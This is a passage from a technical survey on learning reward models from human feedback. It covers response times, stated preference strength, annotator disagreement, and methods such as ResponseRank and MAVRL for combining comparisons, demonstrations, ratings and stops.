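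An earlier paper, *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), studied a system that chooses its own questions and has a fixed amount of a person's time to find their favourite option. For each pair of options, the system divided the sum of the choices by the sum of the response times, then fitted a linear reward to these ratios. As in the variance example, response times helped most when preferences were strong. When preferences were weak, they added little but did no harm.

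The experiments used three datasets of real choices and response times. They simulated each participant's answers to new questions with a drift-diffusion model fitted to that participant. On all three datasets, the system identified the best option more reliably with response times than without them. It also did about as well when it didn't know the non-decision time. This makes sense because the task only required finding the best option, and a constant delay shrinks the estimated differences without reversing them.

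Close comparisons give the most information per choice, but people take longer to answer them. In the simulations, when the person's time was limited, a system that used choices alone did worse if it favoured close comparisons than if it didn't.

### Ranking answers by speed

People differ in how cautious they are, so the same response time can reflect preferences of different strengths. For a reward difference of 1, someone with a barrier of 1 takes 0.76 units of time on average, while a more cautious person with a barrier of 2 takes 1.93. A system that assumed equal barriers would wrongly estimate that the more cautious person had a much weaker preference.

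*ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by comparing response times only within groups, such as one annotator's answers. Within each group, it ranks the answers from fastest to slowest. It assumes that faster answers tend to reflect stronger preferences, but it doesn't need a formula relating response time to reward.

For each comparison, let s be the reward of the chosen option minus the reward of the rejected one. The method adds an artificial last item to the ranking, with s fixed at 0. The Plackett–Luce model, which extends the Bradley–Terry model to rankings, then gives

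P(ranking) = Πⱼ exp(sⱼ) / Σₖ≥ⱼ exp(sₖ).

The product runs over the comparisons from fastest to slowest, and each sum covers comparison j and everything ranked below it, including the artificial item. Training minimises −log P. Since every comparison ranks above the artificial item, the model learns to give chosen options higher rewards than rejected ones. It also learns from the order of the comparisons which reward differences should be larger. If a group contains only one comparison, the loss is the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss, so comparisons without response times can go into the same dataset.

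Suppose an annotator answers one comparison in 1.2 seconds and another in 2.3 seconds. One reward model gives the chosen option a lead of 2 in the fast comparison and 1 in the slow one. A second model gives it a lead of 1 in the fast comparison and 2 in the slow one. The Bradley–Terry loss is 0.44 for both models. The ranking loss is 0.72 for the first and 1.53 for the second, so training favours the model with the larger lead in the fast comparison.

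In the first experiments, the true rewards came from random neural networks, and the researchers simulated the choices and response times. Each training set had 50 comparisons, split into five groups that represented annotators with different speeds. ResponseRank matched the results of ordinary training while using 61% to 83% as much data. The table shows average accuracy on unseen comparisons over 100 runs with the full training sets.

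| Method | Error-free choices and times | Noisy choices and times | Drift-diffusion model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choices alone | 77.7% | 76.9% | 76.3% |
| ResponseRank | 82.1% | 80.8% | 77.7% |
| ResponseRank, all annotators in one group | 73.3% | 71.0% | 69.9% |
| ResponseRank, times shuffled | 69.0% | 67.3% | 67.2% |

The improvement was smallest in the last column, where the times came from the model with the most support in psychology. Grouping was needed in these tests, because ranking all the annotators together did worse than ignoring the times. When the researchers removed the differences in speed between annotators, one large group worked about as well as separate groups, except with drift-diffusion times, where separate groups were still slightly better.

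Learning the sizes of the differences also improved the predicted choices. If A is far better than C, and B is only slightly better than C, then A must be better than B, even if nobody has compared A and B.

### What happened with real annotation times

Kaufmann and colleagues also tested ResponseRank on MultiPref, a dataset of preferences between language models' answers that includes real annotation times. Four people from a pool of 227 annotators judged each pair of answers. To imitate an ordinary dataset, the researchers randomly chose one of the four judgments as the label. They trained reward models based on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and scored them on RewardBench 2, a separate benchmark for reward models. The table gives averages over 30 runs.

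| Signal used to rank the comparisons | Score on RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|
| None (ordinary training) | 52.6% |
| Random order | 47.7% |
| Annotation time | 47.2% |
| Strength stated by the annotator | 53.2% |
| Agreement among four annotators | 55.6% |

Ranking by real times was no better than ranking at random, and it was more than five points worse than ignoring the times. On held-out MultiPref comparisons, ranking by real times also scored about the same as ranking at random (72.4% and 72.2%). Both beat ordinary training with the same settings (70.9%). But ordinary training reached 74.2% when it stopped after two passes through the data instead of three, so the ranking loss probably helped by reducing overfitting.

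The experiment is an imperfect test of response time because the recorded times covered more than the choice. Annotators also had to rate the strength of their preference, judge helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness separately, and give reasons. A simpler task might produce more useful times, but the experiment doesn't show that it would.

The best result came from using annotator agreement instead of response time. This method matched ordinary training with about 30% fewer pairs, but it needed four judgments per pair, which would be expensive to collect for this purpose alone. The agreement score also included the annotators' own ratings of preference strength, counting a slight preference half as much as a clear one.

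Agents in another experiment learned to control simulated robots and a car merging into traffic. The experiment ranked comparisons by differences in the true reward, so it tested whether information about preference strength can help an agent, not whether response times provide it. Without added noise, the agents trained with ResponseRank finished with higher average rewards on three of the four tasks. With only five runs per setting, many of the differences were within the margin of error.

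### When annotators disagree

Reward model training usually pools many people's answers as if they all had the same preferences. If they don't, the majority's choice can differ from the option with the higher average reward. Suppose 70% of people prefer A by 1 unit and 30% prefer B by 3. On average, B is better by 0.2. With a barrier of 1, however, people choose A about 62% of the time, and fitting a Bradley–Terry model to these choices gives the estimate that A is better by 0.24. Collecting more choices makes this estimate more precise but doesn't correct the error.

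Dividing the mean choice by the mean time doesn't solve the problem. In the example it gives A a lead of 0.37, because the ratio is exact only when everyone has the same reward difference. Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026), in *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, instead weight each answer by its own time:

estimated average difference = average of Y · w(T).

They derive a weight function w that makes the estimate correct on average for any mixture of preferences, if everyone follows the drift-diffusion model with the same known barrier. With a barrier of 1, an answer after 0.1 units of time has a weight of 9. The weight falls to 3 after 0.25 units, 1 after 0.5 and 0.16 after 1. In the example, the people who prefer B tend to answer quickly, so their answers count for more. The method doesn't require knowing who gave which answer, and it works even if each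 person answers only once.

The barrier is usually unknown, but researchers can estimate it from the fastest answers, because how often people answer very quickly depends mainly on the barrier and much less on their preferences. Echenique and colleagues prove that with enough data, their estimates of the barrier and the average preference approach the true values. In simulations, the error of their estimates kept falling as the dataset grew, while the Bradley–Terry model's error levelled off.

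They also used real choices and response times from an earlier experiment, in which people chose between a smaller payment now and $10 later. The data included 13,793 choices by 98 people. They first estimated each person's preferences from their choices and averaged them, then tried to recover the direction of this average from anonymous answers. With 5,000 answers, the cosine similarity to the average (1 means the same direction) was about 0.998 with response times and between 0.993 and 0.994 without them.

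This is the most direct evidence here that real response times can improve an estimate of people's preferences. But the improvement is small, with the estimate roughly 3.6 degrees from the target instead of 6.5. The choices also involved only two features, the amount of money and the delay, which people could take in at a glance, so the task was very different from comparing two long answers from a language model.

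*In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) applies the same idea to a model that infers a new group's preferences from examples in its prompt. The paper proves that choices alone aren't enough to adapt to every possible reward, and that adding response times removes this obstacle. The proof again relies on the drift-diffusion model and on several annotators who share the same reward.

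### Asking people how strong their preference is

A more direct method is to ask annotators whether an option is slightly or clearly better. One way to use the answer is to add a margin m to the Bradley–Terry loss:

loss = −log [1 / (1 + exp(−(R(A) − R(B) − m)))].

Here A is the chosen option, and m is larger for stronger preferences. If A's reward is already 1 higher than the other option's, the loss is 0.31 with no margin and 0.69 with a margin of 1, so training pushes the rewards further apart when the annotator reports a strong preference. Meta used such margins for its Llama 2 reward models in 2023 but dropped them for Llama 3 in 2024 because the benefit shrank as the data grew.

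The MultiPref experiment allows a comparison between stated strength and response time, although it used the strength labels for ranking instead of as margins. Stated strength scored six points higher than annotation time on RewardBench 2, but only 0.6 points higher than ordinary training, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.41). There were only two possible labels, and more answers were "slight" than "clear", so a third of the comparisons had no partner of a different strength and had to use the ordinary loss.

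Stated labels avoid the problem of reading time, but one person's "clear" may be another's "slight", so the researchers ranked each annotator's answers separately. Li, Zhang and colleagues mention that ratings and sliders also complicate the interface and make the task more demanding, while recording response time does neither. For language models, current evidence favours stated strength over response time, but it doesn't establish that adding either one works better than using choices alone.

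### Reading time, habit and distraction

For images or short descriptions, non-decision time may be nearly constant, so a system can estimate and subtract it. For longer text, it depends on what the person has to read. At 240 words a minute, someone needs 150 seconds to read two answers of 300 words each. A pair that is 40 words longer takes another 10 seconds, which could easily hide the effect of a stronger preference.

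In the MultiPref data, a typical annotator's response time had a correlation of 0.47 with the length of the text and only −0.08 with how much the four annotators agreed. The negative sign is expected, since people should answer faster when a preference is clear, but the relationship is very weak.

To correct for length, Kaufmann and colleagues compared times only between texts of similar length, and the correlation with agreement weakened further, to −0.05. Longer texts tended to have slightly less agreement, so part of the little information in the times came from length. Reading time may also depend on the preference itself. Someone who notices a serious error in the first paragraph may skip the rest, in which case a short reading time does indicate a strong preference.

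Habit can produce fast answers without strong preferences. An annotator who nearly always picks the longer answer, or the one on the left, can decide almost immediately. In the drift-diffusion model, such a habit corresponds to starting closer to one barrier, but the methods above assume people start halfway between the two. Ranking each annotator's answers separately helps if one person is faster than another, but not if the same person answers some questions by habit and thinks carefully about others.

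Distraction usually has the opposite effect, because someone who stops to check their phone seems to have a weak preference. How much this matters depends on how the method uses the time. In the corrected loss of Sawarni and colleagues, one very long pause can have a large effect, and they propose capping the times. ResponseRank uses only the order of the times within a group, so a ten-minute pause counts the same as any other slowest answer. Echenique and colleagues give slow answers weights close to zero, so a pause mostly just loses the information in that answer. Their method is more sensitive to people who click without looking, since the fastest answers have the largest weights. Random clicks mainly add noise, but clicks that always go to the option on the left can bias the estimate unless the system randomises the positions.

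## Ways to combine the signals in one reward model

An agent trains on a single reward, so different kinds of feedback eventually have to affect that same reward. Designers can do this in four main ways, and many systems use more than one.

| Design | What goes in | What training optimises | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product of likelihoods | Every answer, with a formula and a β for its type | The probability of all the feedback under one reward | Counts related errors as separate evidence |
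| Weighted losses | Any loss for each type, with a weight chosen by the designer | The weighted sum | The weights need tuning, and the scales may conflict |
| Averaged reward models | A separate dataset for each type | Each model's own loss, before averaging | Excludes signals that can't train a reward model alone |
| Prepared data or features | Comparisons, plus pairs or features derived from the extra signal | Usually the ordinary comparison loss | Treats derived labels as if people had given them |

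### Multiplying likelihoods

Two comparisons combine under Bayes' rule by multiplying their likelihoods. Jeon and colleagues point out that this also works for answers of different types, provided that each type has a formula connecting it to the reward:

P(all the feedback | R) = Πᵢ P(answerᵢ | R, βᵢ).

Each type of feedback has its own β, because a person who compares two clips reliably may still be clumsy at pushing a robot arm into a better position. Ghosal and colleagues found that estimating β from real feedback of each type gave better rewards than assuming a default value.

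Taking the negative logarithm turns the product into a sum:

−log P(all the feedback | R) = Σᵢ −log P(answerᵢ | R, βᵢ).

Each term is the log-loss for one answer, so multiplying likelihoods is equivalent to adding log-losses. β and the number of answers take the place of hand-set weights.

In the earlier stopping-time example, a stop after step 2 favoured the first of two candidate rewards by 3.3 to 1. Suppose the person also picks a clip that is better by 1 under the second reward and worse by 1 under the first. With β = 1, this choice favours the second reward by 2.7 to 1, so the two signals together still favour the first by 1.2 to 1. Another choice like it puts the second reward ahead by 2.2 to 1. If β for comparisons were 0.5, three of these choices would be needed to outweigh the stop.

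In general, β isn't quite the same as a weight. A weight of 3 has the same effect as three identical answers, while a β of 3 means the person is more reliable. The table shows how strongly one comparison pushes the two scores apart during training.

| Chosen option's current lead | β = 1, weight 1 | β = 1, weight 3 | β = 3, weight 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.88 | 2.64 | 2.99 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 1.50 | 1.50 |
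| 2 | 0.12 | 0.36 | 0.007 |

With a β of 3, training almost stops pushing the two scores apart once the chosen option scores 2 higher, because a reliable person would nearly always choose it at that gap. Training continues to push them apart if 3 is used as a weight instead.

If β is infinite, the product becomes a set of hard boundaries. Jeon and colleagues used this version for a robot arm whose reward depended on efficiency and on the arm's distances from a person and a table. A hand-written reward that worked in two training scenes ruled out many of the 1,371 candidate rewards, but some of the rest would have moved the arm badly in two other scenes. After they added an improved trajectory and one comparison, every remaining candidate produced the right path in all four scenes. But with hard boundaries, one wrong answer can permanently eliminate the true reward.

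*Learning reward functions from diverse sources of human feedback* (2022) combines passively collected demonstrations with comparisons that the system requests. Starting with the demonstrations affects which comparisons are worth requesting, but the same set of answers would give the same posterior in any order, because order doesn't change the product of their likelihoods.

### When answers depend on each other

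Multiplying the likelihoods requires the answers to be conditionally independent, as assumed earlier, meaning that they are independent once the reward is fixed. This assumption fails if people invent reasons to fit their choices.

In *Aligning to Illusions* (2026), 50 people compared AI responses, and in 200 trials the researchers swapped the chosen response with the rejected one. The participants showed choice blindness, which means failing to notice such a swap and defending a choice one didn't make. Some who didn't report a swap still gave reasons that fitted their original choice, so a reason can also preserve a preference that was recorded incorrectly.

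Reasons that people invent to justify a choice make a system too confident. In the car example from the first section, one candidate reward counts only distance and the other counts only speed. Suppose someone who cares about distance picks the faster clip by mistake, then gives "speed" as the reason. The choice alone gives the speed candidate a probability of 0.73. If the formula for reasons also favours that candidate by 0.73 to 0.27, multiplying the likelihoods raises its probability to 0.88.

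But if this person always invents a reason to match the choice, they would have said "speed" under either reward, so the probability should have stayed at 0.73. If they invent a reason half the time and otherwise answer independently, the correct value is 0.79.

The general formula doesn't need the independence assumption:

P(choice, reason | R) = P(choice | R) · P(reason | choice, R).

It does require a model of how people explain their choices, including how often they invent an explanation. Asking which feature most favoured the chosen option makes the reason depend on the choice, but doesn't account for invented explanations.

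*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) argues that annotators often have no settled preference and construct one on the spot. In two datasets, it found that annotators' inconsistency leaned systematically in particular directions. Removing highly inconsistent annotators changed the majority judgment of harm for 18.6% of prompts. If one passing impression produces an annotator's choice, stated strength of preference and reason, multiplying the likelihoods of these three signals will count that impression three times.

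### What the choice of feedback type reveals

Jeon and colleagues consider independence reasonable when the system decides which type of feedback to request, because the person thinks about only one type at a time. It breaks down when the person can choose, for example, between correcting a robot and turning it off. The likelihood of this "meta-choice", mentioned earlier, is

P(type i | R) = exp(β₀ · Vᵢ(R)) / Σⱼ exp(β₀ · Vⱼ(R)).

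Vᵢ(R) is the average reward of what the robot does after feedback of type i, and β₀ measures how reliably the person picks the best type. The likelihood of the full response is the probability that the person picks that type times the ordinary likelihood of the particular answer.

Suppose a robot earns 0 if the person turns it off. If the person corrects it instead, it earns an average reward of −1 if lava is harmful and 2 if lava is harmless. With β₀ = 1, the person turns it off with probability 0.73 if lava is harmful and 0.12 if it is harmless. Turning the robot off instead of correcting it therefore favours "lava is harmful" by about 6 to 1.

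Jeon and colleagues tested the idea in a simulated grid world. In one layout, every possible correction led through lava, so turning the robot off was the best response. A robot that considered the meta-choice became more confident that lava was bad. In another layout, a correction was best, and the person's choice not to turn the robot off showed that reaching the goal mattered. Using the meta-choice lowered regret in new environments, and the advantage grew with β₀.

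A learner can go wrong by reading meaning into a person's choice of feedback type when that choice has none. When a simulated person picked the type at random, a learner that assumed the choice was deliberate had high regret. Real people may also press the off button because it takes less effort than moving a heavy robot arm. Jeon and colleagues suggest that the model could include this effort.

### Adding weighted losses

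A designer can add losses without having a probability formula for every signal:

loss = λ₁ · loss₁ + λ₂ · loss₂ + …

The mushroom experiments combined whole-option and single-feature losses this way, and EXPAND added a penalty for changes under blurring. The method works with any loss that training can minimise, but someone has to choose the weights λ.

A weight often implies an assumption about noise. If a rating v equals the reward R plus a normally distributed error with standard deviation σ, its negative log-likelihood is

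(v − R)² / (2σ²) + a constant.

A weight of 0.5 on the squared error therefore assumes that σ is 1. If ratings are typically off by 2 points, the corresponding weight is 0.125.

The training procedure can also weight the signals implicitly. Baur and colleagues describe an earlier robotics method by Mehta and Losey that summed losses for demonstrations, corrections and comparisons. Design choices such as sampling rates fixed how much influence each loss had. If a dataset has 100 comparisons for every stop but each training batch has equal numbers of both, each stop counts 100 times as much as each comparison.

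Changing the loss weights can't correct a mismatch between the scales of ratings and comparisons. Suppose people rate two clips 8 and 6 but choose the higher-rated clip only 73% of the time. Squared error is lowest when the rewards differ by 2, while the comparison loss with β = 1 is lowest when they differ by 1. Changing the weights only shifts the learned difference within the range from 1 to 2. Setting β to 0.5 for comparisons removes the conflict, because a difference of 2 then fits both the ratings and the choices.

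Designers also need a way to tell which weights work best. Accuracy on held-out comparisons is easy to measure, but the reward models of Tien and colleagues scored well on it and the robots trained with them still failed. If the held-out comparisons resemble the training comparisons, accuracy on them can miss the benefit of a signal that supplies information they lack.

### Averaging separate reward models

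Another approach trains one reward model for each type of feedback and averages their scores afterwards. Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, tested this with six simulated types:

- ratings from 1 to 10
- comparisons
- demonstrations
- corrections
- descriptions, which gave a score to a group of similar situations and actions
- descriptive preferences, which compared two such groups.

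The experiments used ten environments: six simulated robots learning to walk, run or swim, three driving tasks, and one robot arm. Each dataset had 10,000 short segments or groups. The true reward determined the ratings, comparisons and descriptive feedback, while trained expert agents supplied the demonstrations and corrections.

Descriptions and descriptive preferences generally produced the best agents, and other types of feedback matched or beat comparisons across environments. But the test didn't measure how much work each type would require from a person. Metz and colleagues acknowledge that descriptions would be hard to collect from people.

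Combining the types was less successful. One ensemble averaged all six reward models, and another gave less weight to models that were uncertain about a prediction. On HalfCheetah, a running task, the ensemble matched the best single type and clearly beat the average of the single types. On Walker2d, a walking task, it did no better than that average. Metz and colleagues describe the approach as a proof of concept, and their results don't show a consistent gain over comparisons alone.

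Smaller mixtures of feedback types seemed to work better in a preliminary experiment on HalfCheetah. Every pair without corrections outperformed both of its types used alone. Corrections were the weakest type in that experiment, and mixtures of three types also did considerably better without them. The choice of signals therefore seems as important as the method of combining them.

Differences in scale are a problem here too. Suppose a comparison model scores option A at 2 and option B at 1, while a rating model scores them at 3 and 7. The plain averages are 2.5 and 4, so B wins. But if the comparison model's scores usually vary by 0.5 and the rating model's by 4, dividing by these amounts puts A ahead by 2 in the comparison model and behind by only 1 in the rating model, so A wins. Metz and colleagues normalised the scores in the preliminary experiment for this reason.

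Normalisation gives a model that has learned almost nothing the same spread of scores as a good one. Weighting by uncertainty should reduce this problem, but only if the models estimate their uncertainty well. Metz and colleagues suspect that their models may not have done so.

Averaging is also unsuitable for many supplementary signals. A reward model trained only on response times or unsigned importance answers could learn R or −R equally well, so averaging it with a model trained on comparisons would be as likely to weaken the correct reward as to strengthen it. A model using these signals must also be trained on comparisons, so that they can determine the sign of the reward.

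### Using the extra signal to prepare the data

Designers can instead use the extra signal to change the pairs or features a comparison model learns from. In the mushroom experiments, researchers created new pairs by swapping unmentioned features. CH-Wang and colleagues turned highlighted passages into pairs of revisions, and Forsey-Smerek and colleagues learned context-dependent features before fitting the reward.

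Converting one type of feedback into another often lets designers keep their existing training method, but it can lose information. Metz and colleagues turned each demonstration into a comparison in which it beat random behaviour. A good demonstration is normally evidence that the person couldn't easily do much better. The comparison shows only that the demonstration was better than acting at random, which would also be true of many mediocre attempts.

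Mistakes also become harder to detect. An ordinary comparison loss gives a wrong label from a swap the same weight as a real answer. A separate β for created pairs would reduce the effect of these wrong labels, and the method would then be a product of likelihoods again.

### One reward network with several likelihoods

MAVRL, the system Baur and colleagues introduced with the hazard model for stops, applies the product of likelihoods to neural networks. It learns from comparisons, demonstrations, ratings and stops without first converting them into a common format.

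A shared network called the reward encoder takes a situation s and an action a and outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for the reward. Together they form a normal distribution that approximates the posterior. A second network estimates Q(s, a), the value of taking an action and acting well afterwards. One training step works as follows:

1. Draw a batch of examples from each type of feedback.
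2. Sample a reward for each situation and action from the encoder's distribution.
3. Calculate the log-likelihood of each answer with the formula for its type.
4. Add the results and adjust both networks to increase the total.

Comparisons use the Bradley–Terry model, and stops use the hazard formula given earlier. For demonstrations, the chance of taking action a in situation s is

P(a | s) = exp(β · Q(s, a)) / Σ_b exp(β · Q(s, b)).

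For ratings, the system learns cutpoints ψ that divide the reward scale into categories:

P(rating k) = F(ψₖ − R) − F(ψₖ₋₁ − R).

Here F is the logistic function. With three possible ratings, cutpoints at 0 and 2 and a reward of 1, the probabilities are 0.27, 0.46 and 0.27. The cutpoints don't have to be evenly spaced, so the step from 1 to 2 doesn't have to mean as much as the step from 4 to 5. This avoids the scale conflict in the squared-error example.

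The full objective has two further terms:

objective = Σ (average log-likelihood for each type) − λ_KL · KL + λ_TD · consistency.

The KL term keeps the reward distribution close to a standard normal distribution unless the feedback supports a different one. The consistency term pushes the reward to match the values, so that R(s, a) is close to Q(s, a) − γQ(s′, a′), where s′ and a′ are the next situation and action and γ discounts later rewards. Demonstrations and stops depend on Q, so this term connects them to the reward.

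Baur and colleagues say that this removes the need to balance the types by hand. Designers still have to set or estimate the β values and the other parameters that describe people's behaviour, and tune λ_KL and λ_TD. The published objective averages within each type before adding the types, so with one demonstration and 64 comparisons, the demonstration has 64 times the weight of a single comparison. A strict product would weight every answer equally. An optional importance weighting in one of the tuning procedures may change this balance.

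### What MAVRL gained from combining types

The tests used three small grid worlds and three standard control tasks: swinging up a jointed pendulum (Acrobot), balancing a pole on a cart (CartPole) and landing a spacecraft (LunarLander). A score of 0 corresponds to random behaviour and 100 to an agent trained on the true reward. That agent was only approximately optimal, so scores above 100 are possible. The table shows averages over ten runs.

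| Task | Comparisons | Demonstrations | Demonstrations and stops | Ratings | Ratings and stops | Stops | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid with a cliff | 59.2 | 80.4 | 99.2 | 41.1 | 72.1 | 84.1 | 100.0 |
| Grid with sparse rewards | 80.0 | 95.0 | 100.0 | 58.8 | 70.6 | 90.0 | 100.0 |
| Grid with a trap | 78.3 | 46.5 | 84.9 | 60.4 | 64.1 | 46.1 | 95.3 |
| Acrobot | 74.4 | 99.7 | 99.9 | 99.2 | 98.3 | 99.5 | 97.9 |
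| CartPole | 92.2 | 97.4 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 96.5 | 100.0 |
| LunarLander | 47.5 | 115.7 | 104.5 | 56.6 | 64.0 | 69.3 | 93.5 |

Using all four feedback types worked better than using comparisons alone on every task. Adding stops to demonstrations or ratings helped on all three grids, but the control tasks had less room for improvement. On LunarLander, demonstrations alone did better than any mixture in the table.

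Training one shared model also worked better than averaging separate ones. Averaging after training scored 94.1 on the sparse grid, 54.9 on the cliff grid, 47.3 on the trap grid and 59.9 on LunarLander. Baur and colleagues attribute the gap to separately trained models having different scales and distributing reward differently over a task. MAVRL's results were comparable to or better than those of a method that approximates the posterior by sampling, and each grid run took about 5 seconds instead of about 155.

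Part of the gain came from having more feedback. In the grid worlds, the learner received 64 comparisons, 64 ratings, one demonstration and 256 observations of whether and when a supervisor stopped the agent, and a mixture included the full amount of each type it combined. Baur and colleagues therefore ran another test that gave every method the same total number of examples, 256 for LunarLander and 64 for the other tasks.

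| Task | Comparisons | Demonstrations | Ratings | Stops | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid with a cliff | 59.0 | 45.4 | 61.6 | 16.9 | 61.9 |
| Grid with sparse rewards | 70.0 | 60.7 | 64.7 | 15.0 | 52.9 |
| Grid with a trap | 74.5 | 45.0 | 59.2 | 41.7 | 46.3 |
| Acrobot | 98.3 | 99.6 | 99.8 | 99.8 | 99.8 |
| CartPole | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| LunarLander | 47.5 | 115.7 | 56.6 | 69.3 | 112.4 |

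On the sparse and trap grids, comparisons alone now beat the mixture of all four feedback types. Stops alone fell from 90.0 to 15.0 on the sparse grid when observations dropped from 256 to 64. This fits the earlier description of stops as statistically insufficient.

Adding stops also no longer reliably improved results. On the cliff grid, the score for demonstrations fell from 45.4 to 33.6 when stops took up part of the budget, and the score for ratings fell from 61.6 to 41.2. The grid results are imprecise, with standard errors of up to about 12 points, but they suggest that stops are most useful when they are added to other feedback instead of replacing it. Some pairs of feedback types were still among the best options on the grids.

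The researchers chose the settings and divided the budget in this test based on how well the resulting agents performed on the true reward. Someone training a reward model on feedback from real people couldn't do this, because they wouldn't know the true reward.

### When one signal is wrong

All of MAVRL's feedback was simulated, mostly with the same formulas that the learner used. The simulation also generated each answer independently of the others, so the tests couldn't include someone who makes a mistaken choice and then invents a reason for it. Baur and colleagues did test what happens when the learner's assumptions about one type of feedback are badly wrong.

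The corrupted comparisons and demonstrations were almost random, but the learner assumed they were reliable. The corrupted ratings had added noise, and the supervisor was much less likely to stop the agent than the learner expected. The table compares models trained on only the corrupted type with models trained on all four types.

| Corrupted signal | Cliff grid, that signal alone | Cliff grid, all four | Sparse grid, that signal alone | Sparse grid, all four |
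|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 46.9 | 90.3 | 20.0 | 90.0 |
| Demonstrations | 15.0 | 38.1 | 9.9 | 50.0 |
| Ratings | 29.6 | 100.0 | 30.0 | 100.0 |
| Stops | 29.0 | 100.0 | 20.0 | 90.0 |
| All four | – | 43.2 | – | 50.0 |

The other signals largely made up for corrupted comparisons, ratings or stops, but not for corrupted demonstrations. Corrupting only the demonstrations did about as much damage on these two grids as corrupting all the signals.

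This may be due to how the system weighs demonstrations. With the assumed β of 10, an action whose value is 0.5 higher counts as about 150 times more likely. A demonstration's likelihood is the product of such probabilities over all its steps, and averaging within each feedback type can give a single demonstration as much total weight as all 64 comparisons. A few poor actions could therefore outweigh many correct answers.

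## What to ask and what it costs

MAVRL's equal-budget test measured the budget in examples, so a demonstration counted the same as a single rating, though the two take very different amounts of effort from the person giving the feedback. Response times and stops need no extra work from that person, but reasons, highlights and answers about features do, so a designer has to decide whether these extras are worth asking for.

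### What "cheap" can mean

Feedback can be easy to collect because it takes little time, takes little mental or physical effort, or needs no change to the interface. It may have one of these advantages but lack another. For example, asking how strong a preference is takes only a moment but adds another control to the screen.

In *Low-Burden LLM-Based Preference Learning* (Shankar, Ding and Gao, 2026), ten adults with paralysis watched videos of a robot fetching things in a kitchen and gave feedback on its speed, its distance and how often it notified them. A questionnaire took 4 minutes 10 seconds on average. Describing their preferences in their own words took longer, at 6 minutes 16 seconds, but they rated it less demanding both mentally and physically. Pairwise comparisons were worst on every measure, and participants completed only about 41 within the 30-minute limit. The method needed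 up to 153 comparisons because it covered every pair, so a system that chose which pairs to show would have tired people less.

*Interaction Considerations in Learning from Humans* (Koppol, Admoni and Simmons, 2021) compared four types of feedback in a study of 144 people. Half worked on a game about landing a spacecraft and half on captions for photographs. Everyone gave demonstrations, thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings, comparisons and marks. Marking meant selecting the best stretch of a flight with a slider in the game, or the areas of a photograph that best justified a caption.

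Marking took longest in both tasks, and people rated it the most mentally demanding, the most frustrating and the hardest to use. The study also measured mental effort by having participants press a key whenever a circle turned pink, because people who are concentrating hard on something else tend to react more slowly. But in the photograph task, they reacted fastest while marking. Koppol and colleagues suggest that the longer task may have given them more chances to watch the circle.

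These results are for marking asked as a separate question, so the measured time includes first watching the flight or studying the photograph. A follow-up question about options that someone has just compared avoids most of that work.

### How long follow-ups take

In *Using “Annotator Rationales” to Improve Machine Learning for Text Categorization* (2007), Zaidan, Eisner and Piatko proposed that annotators highlight the evidence for each label. *Why Is That Relevant?* (2016) analysed over 10,000 judgments of whether web pages were relevant to a search, and found that experienced crowd workers took almost no more time when they also gave reasons.

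CH-Wang and colleagues found that annotators took 419 seconds to compare two long answers, and 455 seconds when they also highlighted passages and gave reasons. The extra 36 seconds is hardly enough time to click through about ten highlights per pair, with nearly four reasons for each, so highlighting probably replaced some of the deliberation that a plain choice requires. In both cases, annotators presumably spent most of the time reading.

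The time needed for a comparison varies widely. In *Vibrotactile Preference Learning* (2026), people took an average of 763 seconds to make 40 comparisons between vibrations, or about 19 seconds each, including replays. Annotators for *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a set of reward models for language models, took between 10 seconds and 5 minutes per pair, at an estimated cost of $0.10 to $0.70.

| What people compared | Time per comparison |
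|---|---|
| Clips of one to two seconds (Christiano and colleagues) | 3–5 seconds |
| Vibrations (*Vibrotactile Preference Learning*) | about 19 seconds |
| Videos of an assistive robot (Shankar and colleagues) | about 44 seconds |
| Language model answers (*Skywork-Reward-V2*) | 10 seconds to 5 minutes |
| Long answers about a source document (CH-Wang and colleagues) | about 7 minutes |

### When a follow-up is worth its time

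An annotator's time could always go to another comparison instead. Suppose a comparison takes T_c seconds and yields I_c bits, while a follow-up takes another T_f seconds and adds I_f bits. In the earlier notation, I_f is I(r; f | c), the information that the follow-up adds once the choice is known. Always asking the follow-up gives more information per second than comparisons alone if

(I_c + I_f) / (T_c + T_f) > I_c / T_c.

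Multiplying out and cancelling the shared term leaves the break-even rule:

I_f / T_f > I_c / T_c.

The follow-up must therefore yield more bits per second than a new comparison. For example, using invented numbers, if a comparison takes 20 seconds and yields 0.6 bits, or 0.03 bits per second, a 5-second follow-up has to add more than 0.15 bits. In ten minutes, an annotator could make 30 comparisons for 18 bits, or 24 comparisons with follow-ups. If each follow-up adds 0.3 bits, the second plan yields 21.6 bits. If each adds only 0.1, it yields 16.8 bits, less than comparisons alone.

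The follow-up is quick because the person has already studied the pair. If studying the pair takes 15 of the 20 seconds, the same question about an unfamiliar pair would take 20 seconds and would have to yield more than 0.6 bits.

Follow-ups are therefore easiest to justify when comparisons are slow. In the highlighting study, the extra work added 9% to the time, so to be worthwhile it only had to add 9% as much information as a comparison. If comparing two short video clips takes 4 seconds, a 5-second follow-up would have to add 25% more information than a new comparison.

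Response times and stops add no annotator time, so by this rule any information in them is worth having if the system interprets it correctly. The rule also works with money or rated effort instead of seconds, though the answer may change. It assumes that every comparison is equally informative, but in practice new comparisons become more redundant as the system learns, and people get tired.

### Choosing the type of question

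A system that can ask several types of question can estimate beforehand how much each would reveal. Jeon and colleagues propose choosing the type i with the highest expected information gain:

IGᵢ = average of log₂ [ P(c | R) / Σ_R′ P(c | R′) · P(R′) ].

The average is over the candidate rewards R, weighted by their current probabilities, and over the answers c that a person with each reward might give. The fraction compares the chance of an answer under one reward with its average chance under all of them. If every candidate predicts the same answers, the fraction is always 1 and the gain is zero.

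Jeon and colleagues note that costs are easy to include. Two simple ways are

score = IGᵢ / Cᵢ  or  score = IGᵢ − κCᵢ,

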